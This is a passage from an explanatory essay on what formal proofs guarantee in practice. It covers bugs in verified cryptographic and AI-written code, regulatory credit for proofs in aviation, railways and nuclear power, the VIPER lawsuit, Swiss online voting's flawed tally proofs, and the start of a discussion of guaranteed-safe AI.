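*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later raised the count to 13 flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, also compared Cryspen's work with Amazon's verified cryptography. Both projects had the same types of failure, but they differed greatly in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

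Kobeissi has a commercial interest in criticizing Cryspen. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May it released hpke-ng, a competitor to Cryspen's hpke-rs. One person quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* felt that Kobeissi's handling of the affair "never seemed to be in good faith or proportional". Symbolic Software also overstates the rounding error by claiming that the specification was wrong for every input, when both formulas give 0 for d = 11 and x = 0. But the code is public and anyone can confirm the rounding error by hand, so the finding does not depend on Kobeissi's motives.

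Cryspen began revising its documentation in February and filed its own security advisories in March. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories". According to slides from the OpenSSL Conference's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Cryspen's verification work has also helped others by leading to the discovery of a flaw in several other implementations, where the time a division took depended on a secret.

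### Other audits, including code written by AI

Faulty specifications did not cause faulty code in the Cryspen case, but they did in an implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets someone prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. The implementation came with proofs in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and was presented as guaranteeing soundness and secrecy, the two properties people use such a protocol for. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) audited it in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* and found failures in both. The soundness proof had been done incorrectly, and an attacker could make an honest user accept a false claim. The definition of secrecy was too weak, which allowed the other party to recover the secret. Pereira had helped write the original, so he was partly correcting his own work.

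Apple has published evidence in favor of verification. In May 2026 it released proofs for its versions of ML-KEM and a related signature method, which are part of a library on more than 2.5 billion devices. The work took more than 50,000 proof steps. While writing the proofs, Apple's engineers found that an early version of the signature code lacked a step and would have produced wrong results in rare cases. Existing tests had missed the error, and the engineers fixed it before release. They also had to repair an error in another organization's proof. This is a company's account of its own success, but it records errors that developers removed while writing proofs, which bug hunts in finished software cannot measure. Apple still tests the code, partly because its proofs assume a correct compiler and do not cover every message size.

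AI systems now write both programs and proofs. Ten AI agents wrote the verified Lean version of the compression library zlib that de Moura used as an example. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how another AI agent attacked it. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent then ran the program about 106 million times on inputs designed to break it.

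It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive reader, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several billion gigabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but a 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before returning to zero. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

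Developers can avoid relying on Lean's compiler. Amazon uses SampCert, a verified Lean program, to add random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's data from them. According to slides from Lean (2026), the developers translate SampCert with a custom tool instead of Lean's compiler. They therefore have to trust that tool, but not the compiler, where Trail of Bits found the mismatch with Lean's logic.

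AI can also look for errors in existing software by trying to prove it correct. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The agents also wrote the specifications. A bug found this way is useful whoever wrote the specification, but the successful proofs are harder to interpret because a person has to read all the theorems to know what they guarantee.

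### Where the failures occur

Four of these investigations give counts that can be put side by side.

| Investigation | Surrounding code | Specifications, models and proofs | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: CompCert, excluding crashes | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues: three distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Kobeissi: libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!: Lean version of zlib | 1 | 0 | 1 |
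| Total | 27 | 8 | 4 |

About 70 per cent of the 39 bugs were in surrounding code, 20 per cent in specifications, models or proofs, and 10 per cent in tools. None of the bugs was a case of code violating a property that a completed, checked proof had established for it. The closest case is the Verdi function that ran out of memory, which the table counts as surrounding code, following Fonseca and colleagues.

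These percentages are not failure rates. The investigators used different methods, and one was criticizing another firm's product. None of the 39 bugs was in hardware, but Fonseca and colleagues excluded hardware from their study, and the other investigators were not looking for hardware faults.

The absence of failures in proved code is also partly a matter of definition. If the checker works correctly, proved code meets its specification, so any failure must come from the specification, the assumptions or the tools. IronFleet could have handled requests twice without violating its theorem, and investigators would have recorded the failure as a specification bug. The disappearance of whole categories of error, such as the protocol mistakes common in other distributed systems, is more informative because outsiders can recognize those errors without consulting a specification.

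There is good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover. Faults in unverified code can still affect users, for example by preventing messages from decrypting. There is much less evidence about how far proofs reduce failures in use, because none of these studies followed verified and unverified products through years of service and compared the harm.

Verified projects are also few, and the people who work on them are unusually careful, so some of the credit given to the seL4 and CompCert proofs may belong to developers who would have written good code anyway. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems, all research prototypes, and warn against generalizing from 16 bugs. AI-written proofs might provide a broader sample by making verification practical for ordinary teams, but those teams may be less careful about specifications.

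Developers also tend to verify software whose correct behaviour somebody has already defined. A compiler has a language standard, and ML-KEM has a published standard with exact formulas. Even with those formulas, Cryspen's specialists wrote down the wrong constant, and it went uncorrected for 18 months.

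## How regulators and courts have treated proofs about computer systems

Cryspen's customers had to work out for themselves what "verified" covered. Airline passengers can't do that, so a regulator examines the evidence about an aircraft's software on their behalf. Most of this evidence comes from testing. Some manufacturers have asked for regulatory credit, which here means that the regulator accepts a proof in place of another kind of evidence.

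In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that proof should eventually become compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. The Ministry of Defence was already developing a microprocessor for such systems. A dispute over whether anyone had proved it correct ended in a lawsuit.

### The VIPER microprocessor

Three researchers at the ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, designed VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple so that people could reason about it, and made it stop whenever it detected an error. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, their plan for proving the design correct began with describing the chip at four levels of increasing detail: what each instruction should do (A), the steps in carrying it out (B), the chip's main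 components (C) and the individual logic gates (D). Proofs that each level agreed with the one above would then connect the gates to the specification.

RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to check the upper levels with HOL, an ancestor of HOL Light. The table shows how much of the chain existed when outsiders reviewed it.

| Levels compared | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Cohn's proof in HOL, with over a million steps | Complete |
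| B and C | None | No proof |
| A and C | Cohn's analysis in HOL, with over seven million steps | Unfinished |
| C and D | Simulation with over 6,000 patterns of input | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

The one complete proof established little about the chip. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains that levels A and B represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so the proof did not cover whether VIPER could add. Cohn did find mistakes in the description of level B, even though Cullyer had already spent three weeks proving the same link by hand. In one place, the description had the chip check whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips themselves did not have this error, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. This also meant that the proof was only loosely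 connected to the product.

For levels A and C, Cohn worked out what the components would do for each instruction but did not prove that the results matched the specification. She stopped in 1988 because finishing would have taken much more work and been of "dwindling research interest".

RSRE compared the components with the gates using a method it called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so when one input is 0, a single test covers both values of the other. This made it practical to test many circuits completely, but not the 32-bit arithmetic unit, because two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion. RSRE instead tested 4-bit slices of the unit, where two numbers have only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and relied on ordinary engineering arguments about how the eight slices worked together.

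NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a company in Texas. The resulting *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) identified gaps in the chip's specification, including two in Level A. Level A did not cover what happens when someone resets the chip or when its memory fails to respond, although stopping safely in such cases was one of VIPER's selling points. It also omitted signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program correctly added 5 and −3. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified" but only simulated extensively and checked informally.

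Computational Logic was a rival, since it was developing its own verified processor, but VIPER's designers largely accepted its criticisms. Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft. Kershaw wrote a foreword to the final report, citing Fetzer and conceding that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device.

### The lawsuit

By then several companies had invested in VIPER. In late 1986 RSRE claimed that its designers had used formal methods to prove that the gates conformed to the specification, but it made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. A 1988 advertisement by Digby Dyke left out that qualification and presented VIPER as the first processor on the market to come with a formal specification and a proof that the finished chip met it. MacKenzie identifies Dyke as the managing director of Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had contracted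 with the ministry to sell VIPER's software tools. Charter later complained about the claim that Dyke had helped to spread.

VIPER sold badly. It was slow, and customers preferred familiar processors, even ones they knew had bugs. Government policy prevented the ministry from making its suppliers use the chip. One defence project adopted it, and the only civil customer used it to control signals at Australian level crossings. In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard. MacKenzie (2006), in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, cites an email of 5 June 1991 headed "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn".

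MacKenzie thinks the judges would have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. After the case ended, Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, defended a broad meaning, arguing that if only formal proofs count, most of mathematics is unproven. This is a fair defence of handwritten proofs, but VIPER's proof had gaps. Even an informal proof has to cover every case, and RSRE had not shown that its test patterns did. A court could perhaps have decided the case on that ground, without choosing between definitions of proof.

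The dispute was over the evidence that the VIPER chips were correct, though nobody had found a fault in them. Researchers continued to improve that evidence. *Formal verification of VIPER's ALU* (Wong, 1993) formally proved that the 4-bit slices together perform all thirteen operations of the 32-bit arithmetic unit, which closed one of the gaps Brock and Hunt had found.

The ministry's interim standard for safety-critical software, issued in April 1991, distinguished formal proof from the kind of "rigorous argument" that scientists publish. The ministry preferred formal proof for the most critical software but allowed exceptions. MacKenzie predicted that once people agreed on the form of a proof, they would go to court over which rules of logic it could use. In the dispute over Cryspen's library, at least, critics attacked specifications and unproved code rather than the logic.

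### How aviation gives credit for a proof

Aviation has the most detailed rules for using a proof in place of tests. Authorities in the United States and Europe assess airliner software against DO-178C, a standard that industry and regulators wrote together. Developers turn a system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements for individual functions, then source code, and finally executable code. They must show that each stage agrees with the one before. How much evidence they need depends on how dangerous a failure would be, which is graded from level A (catastrophic) down to level E.

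The 1992 version of the standard mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that an applicant who wanted credit for a proof had the whole burden of persuading the authority. DO-178C appeared later that year with a supplement, DO-333, that sets out when a proof can replace a test or a review.

The supplement also had to replace a check on the tests themselves. Developers normally measure which parts of the code their tests exercise. An unexercised part may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose. This measurement makes no sense for a proof, which does not run the code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain the four duties that DO-333 puts in its place:

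1. Justify every assumption behind the proof.
2. Show that the requirements specify an output for every input.
3. Show that outputs depend only on the inputs they should depend on.
4. Look for code that corresponds to no requirement.

### From a requirement to a proof and a remaining test

Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give an example from real Airbus software. A device copies data into memory without involving the main processor, and a small function reports whether it has finished. The function reads the device's status register, a group of 32 bits, in which one bit means "busy" and another means "error". The low-level requirement is to read the register exactly once and then return one of three answers:

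| Busy bit | Error bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | BUSY |
| 0 | 1 | ERROR |
| 0 | 0 | OK |

With shortened names, the C code is:

```
status = channel->SR;
if (status & 0x04)      result = BUSY;
else if (status & 0x10) result = ERROR;
else                    result = OK;
```

The first line reads the register. The expressions `status & 0x04` and `status & 0x10` pick out the busy and error bits.

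In Airbus's older process, an engineer read an informal requirement, chose some register values by hand, worked out the expected answers and ran the function on the target hardware. Colleagues then reviewed the tests. A 32-bit register has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the engineer could try only a few.

In the new process, the engineer writes the requirement as a formal contract, a set of conditions on the function's inputs and results. The tool Frama-C combines the contract with the code to produce logical formulas, such as "if the busy bit is 1, the result is BUSY". An automatic solver then proves them for every possible value, and for this function it needed no human help. The proof replaces both the unit test and the review that compared the source code with the low-level requirement.

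The engineers still have to fulfil the four duties. The proof assumes, for instance, that the function receives a valid memory address, and Airbus checks such assumptions with another analysis tool. The table of answers covers all four combinations of the two bits, so the requirement is complete. A data-flow tool can confirm that the answer depends only on the status register. A human reviewer still has to find any code that can never run.

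Someone must also confirm that the contract expresses the informal requirement and that the compiler has preserved the proved property in the executable code. Airbus was planning to use CompCert, a verified compiler, for the second task.

Integration tests on the target hardware remain, and they check the assembled software against its high-level requirements, which Airbus writes in ordinary language. They can also catch errors that the unit proof misses because the code and its specification share them. The hardware manual in this example numbers bits from the left, starting at 0, and places "busy" at bit 29. Its value is therefore 2³¹⁻²⁹ = 2² = 4, the `0x04` in the code. An engineer who counted from the right would get 2²⁹. If the contract and the code both contained that mistake, the proof would succeed but the function would check the wrong bit, which a test with the real device could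 reveal.

Brown, Delseny and colleagues made the same distinction in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, while they were helping to draft the supplement. They thought proofs could replace tests of particular properties, but that "testing will always remain mandatory" for executable code.

### Approving the tools

A developer who wants to skip a test because a tool has proved something must first qualify the tool by giving the authority evidence that it is reliable for that use. A companion document, DO-330, describes what to submit. The approval covers the tool only in a stated context, which Brahmi and colleagues explain includes the tool's settings and the processor, operating system and libraries of the machine that runs it. Under Airbus's older practice, the number of combinations of settings and machines grew so quickly that engineers sometimes had to keep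 obsolete computers working for old projects. Airbus's newer system detects an unqualified combination and runs the qualification tests automatically.

Mathematicians deal with the same worry by keeping the kernel small and running other checkers on the proof. Aviation authorities look mainly for documented evidence that the developer's tool works in the setting where it is used. The developer remains responsible for the aircraft even if the tool is wrong.

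### How much industry uses this route

Airbus began moving formal verification from research to its software teams in 2001, and used it to replace some unit tests on the A380, A400M and A350. At first it had to negotiate this with the authorities because DO-333 did not yet exist. By 2018, according to Brahmi and colleagues, two medium-sized projects were using the new process. Proof could verify about 90 per cent of the code, and about 90 per cent of the proofs were automatic. Airbus had not reached its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. It was confident of a 50 per cent cut, but had no definite measurements yet.

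Few other developers seem to have claimed credit for formal methods, since credit normally depends on a qualified tool. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* describes a study that the agency began in 2014, with encouragement from the US aviation regulator, because developers had rarely qualified formal-methods tools. The study could only simulate the qualification of two tools. An earlier NASA project had hired Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work through examples for a flight guidance system, and Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents those examples. In the introduction, NASA says it expects developers to need more guidance than DO-333 provides. Nine years after DO-333 appeared, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) was still explaining which objectives apply when a proof concerns executable code.

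The economics also discourage newcomers. At Dassault, engineers used proof to check that abnormal inputs could not upset the flight-control software of its Falcon jets. Moy and Ledinot report that the first analysis took one person about a month, as long as the manual analysis it replaced. Engineers could reuse the analysis for later releases, saving about a month each time. Proof would therefore save roughly four months over five releases but nothing on a single release, and a major design change could require more expert work.

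Safety gives companies less reason to switch from testing to proofs than one might expect. Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths since 1992 attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. They add that errors in aircraft in service tend to be errors in the requirements, which a proof about code does not catch. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit this description because the software's design allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly in response to a faulty sensor. Airbus and Dassault adopted proofs mainly because testing and manual analysis had become expensive. The evidence on savings comes from companies that use or sell the tools, and it would be more convincing if outsiders had measured the savings.

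### Railways

Long before DO-333, the Paris transport operator RATP promoted the B method for proving properties of software. Engineers start with a short mathematical description of a system, which might require only that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail until they have a program, proving at each step that the new version preserves the properties of the previous one.

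Matra Transport used B for the safety-critical software of Métro line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998. The proofs replaced unit tests for this software. The company still tested the complete system, including on the track, and reported that these tests found no errors in the proved code. The trains' computers also used coded data to detect processor faults, which the proofs could not rule out.

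Suppliers have since reused B models from one metro to the next, which spreads the cost of the proofs. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2023), in *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, describe a smaller application, controllers for platform doors, which the French authorities accepted. They work for ClearSy, which develops the main B software, but they say plainly that the guarantee holds only while no component fails.

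EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, came after line 14. It "highly recommended" formal methods for the two highest safety levels but did not require them, and suppliers could choose other approved combinations of techniques. An assessor independent of the development team examined the software and the justification for using the tools. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.

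### Secure computers and nuclear reactors

Security agencies have mostly asked for proofs in addition to tests. In 1983 the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" required developers who wanted its highest rating to prove that a system's design conformed to a formal model of security. The Common Criteria, an international standard, later replaced it. The highest of its seven assurance levels requires formal descriptions of the security policy and the design, with proofs that they agree. Even at that level, an independent laboratory tests the product and tries to break into it, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

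A certificate covers a particular version in a particular configuration, which suits a smart card better than software that changes every week. In February 2025 the European Union began to apply EUCC, its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The scheme's two levels differ in how capable an attacker the product must resist, so a product can reach the upper level without a formal proof.

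In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator would not license Ontario Hydro's Darlington power station until the utility provided something close to a proof that the software in both of the station's emergency shutdown systems was correct. Tests had not convinced the regulator, which took advice from the computer scientist David Parnas. One team wrote tables of what the programs should do for each range of readings, another derived tables from the code, and a third proved by hand that the two sets agreed. The utility also ran random tests that imitated reactor conditions. The regulator accepted the software in 1990 but wanted a replacement that would be easier to maintain.

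### What made regulators willing

The table compares the four regimes.

| Regime | What a proof replaces | Testing that remains | Who judges the tools | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Unit tests and some reviews | Integration tests on the target hardware | The aviation authority, for each project | The manufacturer |
| Railways (B method) | Unit tests | Tests of the whole system and on the track | An independent assessor | The supplier and the operator |
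| Security (highest level) | Informal arguments about the design, but no tests | Functional tests and attempted break-ins | The laboratory and the national body | The developer |
| Nuclear power (Darlington) | No tests | Functional and random tests | The regulator, which reviewed a manual method | The utility |

All four regimes applied proofs to narrow properties. A shutdown system must act when a reading passes a limit, and the Airbus function must translate two bits into one of three answers. Engineers can specify such requirements completely. None of the regimes gave credit for a proof that an aircraft or a reactor is safe as a whole.

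Stable designs helped make the proofs practical, as the Falcon software and the reused metro models show. Qualified tools were less essential, since the Darlington teams worked by hand. But the manual work took so much labour that it would be hard to repeat for a larger program.

Expertise seems to have mattered in every case. RATP supported the B method itself, and the Canadian regulator hired Parnas. Airbus had specialists who could explain their proofs to the authorities, and by the time DO-333 gave general permission, the company had a ten-year record. A newcomer with an equally good proof but no record would probably have had a harder time. Four cases, all ending in acceptance, cannot show which of these conditions a regulator would require.

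VIPER was a simple chip with a narrow purpose, designed by experts, but the work around it was divided. RSRE designed the chip, Cohn worked on the proofs, Charter sold the tools, and two other companies made the chips. An aircraft manufacturer has to show a regulator that such pieces of work fit together before its aircraft can carry passengers, but nobody had to do this for VIPER before the advertising began.

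## What the public can take from a proof it cannot read

Airline passengers accept an aircraft's certificate without asking to see the evidence behind it. Trust is harder to earn in elections, because the officials who organize them may care who wins, and the losing side has to believe that it lost. Governments that wanted computers to record votes had to decide whether citizens should take experts' word that the computers were right. Germany's highest court decided they should not, and Switzerland has spent two decades looking for a form of mathematical evidence that its voters could accept.

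### The German ruling

In the 2005 German federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A federal institute had tested the machines and the Interior Ministry had approved them, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. After two people challenged the election, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

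The court compared the voting machines with paper ballots. Falsifying many ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas an error in voting software is hard to see from outside and can affect every machine that runs it. The display on Nedap's machines showed voters that the machine had registered a vote, but not what it had stored. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, which would reveal a missing vote but not an altered one. A recount would only have read the same memory again.

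The court held that official testing and secure storage of the machines could not make up for this. Publishing the test reports and source code would not have helped much either, because only specialists can evaluate them. The court let the election result stand, and its objection did not depend on anyone finding a miscount.

A machine-checked proof of Nedap's software would probably have failed the same test, because an ordinary voter could not have judged its formal statement or confirmed that the polling-station computer was running the proved program. The court did not ban voting computers, however, and suggested machines that also print each vote on paper for the voter to inspect, or scanners that read ballots marked by hand. A hand count of the paper would expose a wrong total, whether it came from a bug, a faulty chip or fraud. The court left open whether other technical methods could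 satisfy the constitution.

Almost any adult can watch a count, including supporters of the losing party, but very few people can check voting software. That difference matters even though hardly anyone watches a count and most Germans rely on other people's checks. The court allowed some exceptions, such as postal voting, which is less open to public view but lets more people take part. A legislature might defend online voting for citizens abroad in the same way, though the court did not consider that case.

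### What a Swiss voter can check

Swiss cantons have offered online voting in more than 300 trials since 2004. Under the current rules, voters check one step and auditors check the rest.

Before each vote, the voter receives a sheet by post with a different secret code for every possible answer. After the voter chooses an answer online, the system sends back the code for the answer it received. If a virus on the voter's computer changes "yes" to "no", the system returns the code for "no", and the virus cannot display the code for "yes" because it has no access to the sheet. The voter needs no expertise to notice the mismatch, and can then stop and vote by post or in person.

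The voter cannot check the count in this way. Several servers shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a person, and then decrypt them. Each server produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has not changed or dropped any votes, and auditors check these proofs with a program. I call them *tally proofs* because each one concerns a particular count.

The system's developer must also supply two *protocol proofs*, mathematical arguments that the method itself is secure. One shows that an attacker who cheated undetected would have to solve a computing problem that experts believe is intractable. The other assumes the encryption is unbreakable and checks the sequence of messages for flaws. The rules require proofs of the usual academic kind, not ones written in a proof assistant. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Audit concept v1.6* (2025) requires outside experts to review the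 proofs.

The guarantees hold only if the codes are generated and printed correctly, at least one of four separate "control components" is trustworthy, and the auditors' own equipment is trustworthy too. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, which explains the current rules, states that "no proof can confirm with absolute certainty" that the system has processed every vote correctly.

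### The false proofs of 2019

Four cantons had used an earlier system, sVote, since 2016. Swiss Post proposed a new version in 2018 that was supposed to let auditors verify the whole count. In 2019 Lewis, Pereira and Teague, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, showed that a cheating server could turn valid votes into nonsense that would not be counted, and produce false tally proofs that "verify perfectly". A longer paper with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes further flaws, including one that affected the voters' codes.

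A simplified example shows how a false proof could pass. All numbers here are remainders after division by 23. The voter's computer has a secret number k = 3 and has published K = 2³ = 8. It wants to prove that a number F equals Eᵏ without revealing k. It picks a random number a and computes A = 2ᵃ and B = Eᵃ. A hash function, which turns data into an unpredictable number, then produces a challenge c. The computer answers with z = a + ck, and the checker tests whether

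2ᶻ = A · Kᶜ and Eᶻ = B · Fᶜ.

An honest computer always passes, because E^(a + ck) = Eᵃ · (Eᵏ)ᶜ. The method is safe only if the computer must fix every number before it gets c. sVote left E out of the hash, so a cheat could choose it last. Suppose the cheat picks a = 4, which makes A = 16, and invents B = 4 and F = 9. If the hash gives c = 2, then z = 4 + 2 · 3 = 10. The cheat now needs an E with E¹⁰ = 4 · 9². E = 12 works, since both sides leave remainder 2. The other test also passes, because 2¹⁰ and 16 · 8² are both 1,024. But 12³ leaves remainder 3, so the claim that it equals 9 is false.

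The real system used numbers of 2,048 bits, but finding a suitable E was still easy. An infected computer could have submitted a meaningless vote and still shown the voter the right codes. Some of these attacks would have left a trace, such as a suspicious number of invalid votes. Another flaw, in the proofs about shuffling, could have let a server replace votes without leaving such a trace if it knew a hidden relation between some of the system's public numbers. Nobody could rule out that a server knew this relation, because sVote included no evidence of how those numbers had been chosen.

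sVote's developers relied on a valid security theorem that assumes the claim is fixed in advance, but they let the prover choose the claim afterwards. Haines and colleagues also found that the decryption proof in the system's security report appeared correct but was not the one in the software. As with Cryspen's library, people could have read a sound argument and drawn the wrong conclusion about the product.

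### The redesign and the current trials

No canton used sVote in the May 2019 referendum or that October's federal elections. Swiss Post withdrew it to work on a new version, and Geneva shut down its own system, so by mid-2019 nobody in Switzerland could vote online.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery acknowledged that earlier evaluations and certifications had missed the flaws. Cantons or their suppliers had commissioned most of those certifications. Since July 2022 the Chancellery has commissioned most examinations itself, from experts independent of the supplier. Developers must publish the source code and documentation, and pay outsiders for useful reports of security flaws. People can now download the material anonymously, whereas in 2019 official access required a confidentiality agreement, and Haines and colleagues worked from copies circulating online. Online voting is limited to 30 per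 cent of a canton's electorate and 10 per cent of the national electorate, not counting citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities.

Trials resumed in 2023, and the experts are still finding things to fix. *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (Haenni, Koenig and Locher, 2026) reports 27 new issues from the second half of 2025, and another 62 from their 2024 examination that were still waiting for planned changes. Not all are security holes; one of the new issues only suggests removing a redundant loop. But some problems are fundamental enough that Swiss Post is replacing the whole cryptographic protocol, in a release announced for 2026 or 2027. In August 2026 Swiss Post said that its latest public test had found no critical flaws and one high-risk issue (Swissinfo, *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities*, 2026).

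The trials remain small. La Télé's *Lucerne autorisée à tester le vote électronique jusqu'en novembre 2028* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, about 181,000 people in four cantons, or 3.24 per cent of the Swiss electorate, had permission to vote online that September. Neuchâtel received a two-year licence starting with the November vote, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026). Geneva's parliament has approved a return to online voting from June 2027, this time on Swiss Post's system, according to ICTjournal's *Genève prépare le retour du vote électronique* (2026). Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) reports that Swisscom, the telecommunications company, will run part of the system from 2028.

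In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes because it could not decrypt them. The federal government blamed the canton's PIN-protected USB keys and said the problem had nothing to do with Swiss Post's system. That distinction matters to an engineer, but probably not to the people whose votes were not counted. The proofs are meant to reveal altered votes, and they cannot guarantee that officials will be able to decrypt the votes.

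### Whether voters do their part

The codes reveal tampering only if voters compare them and report a mismatch. Not everyone has to. Suppose one voter in ten checks, and a virus has a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing the right code, the most the rules allow for a blind guess. An altered vote then escapes notice with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001.

If the virus alters 100 votes, the chance that no voter notices is 0.9001¹⁰⁰, or about one in 37,000. If it alters only ten, the chance is about 35 per cent. So a few careful voters can protect the others against a large fraud, but not against a small one that decides a close local vote. This calculation assumes that the virus cannot predict who will check, that voters complain when the codes differ rather than blaming themselves, and that officials take the complaints seriously.

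The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. The Chancellery left the real rate and ways to raise it as questions for researchers. It warns that attackers may try to talk voters out of checking, and that verification can increase confidence only if voters understand what it is for.

The printed record that the German court suggested also depends on voters checking it. A hand count of the paper would expose a machine that printed the right vote but stored a different one. But if the machine also printed the wrong vote, only a voter who read the printout could notice.

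### Relying on other people's checks

Most people will never check a tally proof, just as most people who accept the Riemann Hypothesis proof that Lean's users certified in November 2026 never ran a checker on it. They can still have good reason to trust such a proof if capable critics were free to look for mistakes and had a motive to publish them. Only under those conditions is the critics' silence informative. Swiss law let anyone study sVote's code and publish the results, and the authorities acted on what researchers found. Nedap's critics could not even read the test reports, so their failure to find a faulty line of code would have meant little.

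Relying on an institution's record is easier for the public, but it is also less informative. Before 2019 a Swiss voter could have pointed to years of trials and an official certificate, but neither had revealed the flaws. A record of publishing and correcting mistakes is better evidence than a record with no reported mistakes. However, a voter who reads about 27 new issues may conclude that the system is getting worse, when the examiners may simply be doing their job.

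Polls suggest that Americans want someone other than the developer to check AI systems. In 2025 Gallup found that 72 per cent thought independent experts should test the systems for safety before release, while only 16 per cent would let each company write its own safety rules. In a May 2026 poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71 per cent of Republican voters chose mandatory testing, 17 per cent voluntary testing by companies, and 12 per cent release without testing. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters the following month, in which majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards and 86 per cent of respondents wanted a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems.

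The wording of the questions limits what we can conclude from these answers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a June 2026 survey that asked how much people supported having powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Someone can support that rule without having decided whether to believe the evaluators. We also can't infer from a person's wish for a guaranteed off switch what evidence they would accept as a guarantee.

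None of these questions measured how people respond to a formal proof that an AI system is safe. Researchers could show different groups the same safety claim, supported by test results, a proof, or a proof that hostile experts had tried to discredit. The researchers should ask people what they think the claim covers as well as how much they trust it. If the word "proved" made people more confident but also led them to believe that the system could do no harm, they would be trusting a broader claim than the one proved.

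## What a formal safety claim about an AI system would have to say

To prove that an AI system is safe, somebody first has to state what "safe" means and where the system is supposed to be safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the best-known plan for doing this. The paper, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave a common name to several existing research agendas. Under its definition, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper also argues that once a system is dangerous enough, its developer should have to provide such evidence before using it.

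### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a dam 10 metres high. It has learned to release water when electricity prices are high, and nobody understands how it makes its decisions.

The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. It might include the assumptions that rivers and rain raise the water by at most 1 metre per hour and that an open gate lowers it by 2 metres per hour. The safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes, here those in which the water never rises above 10 metres. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

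It would be hard to prove anything about the AI's own reasoning, so the engineers add a simple rule. At the start of each hour, if the water is above 8 metres, the gate opens for the whole hour, whatever the AI wants. Supporters of the proposal call a component that can overrule an AI in this way a gatekeeper. The proof then takes three steps:

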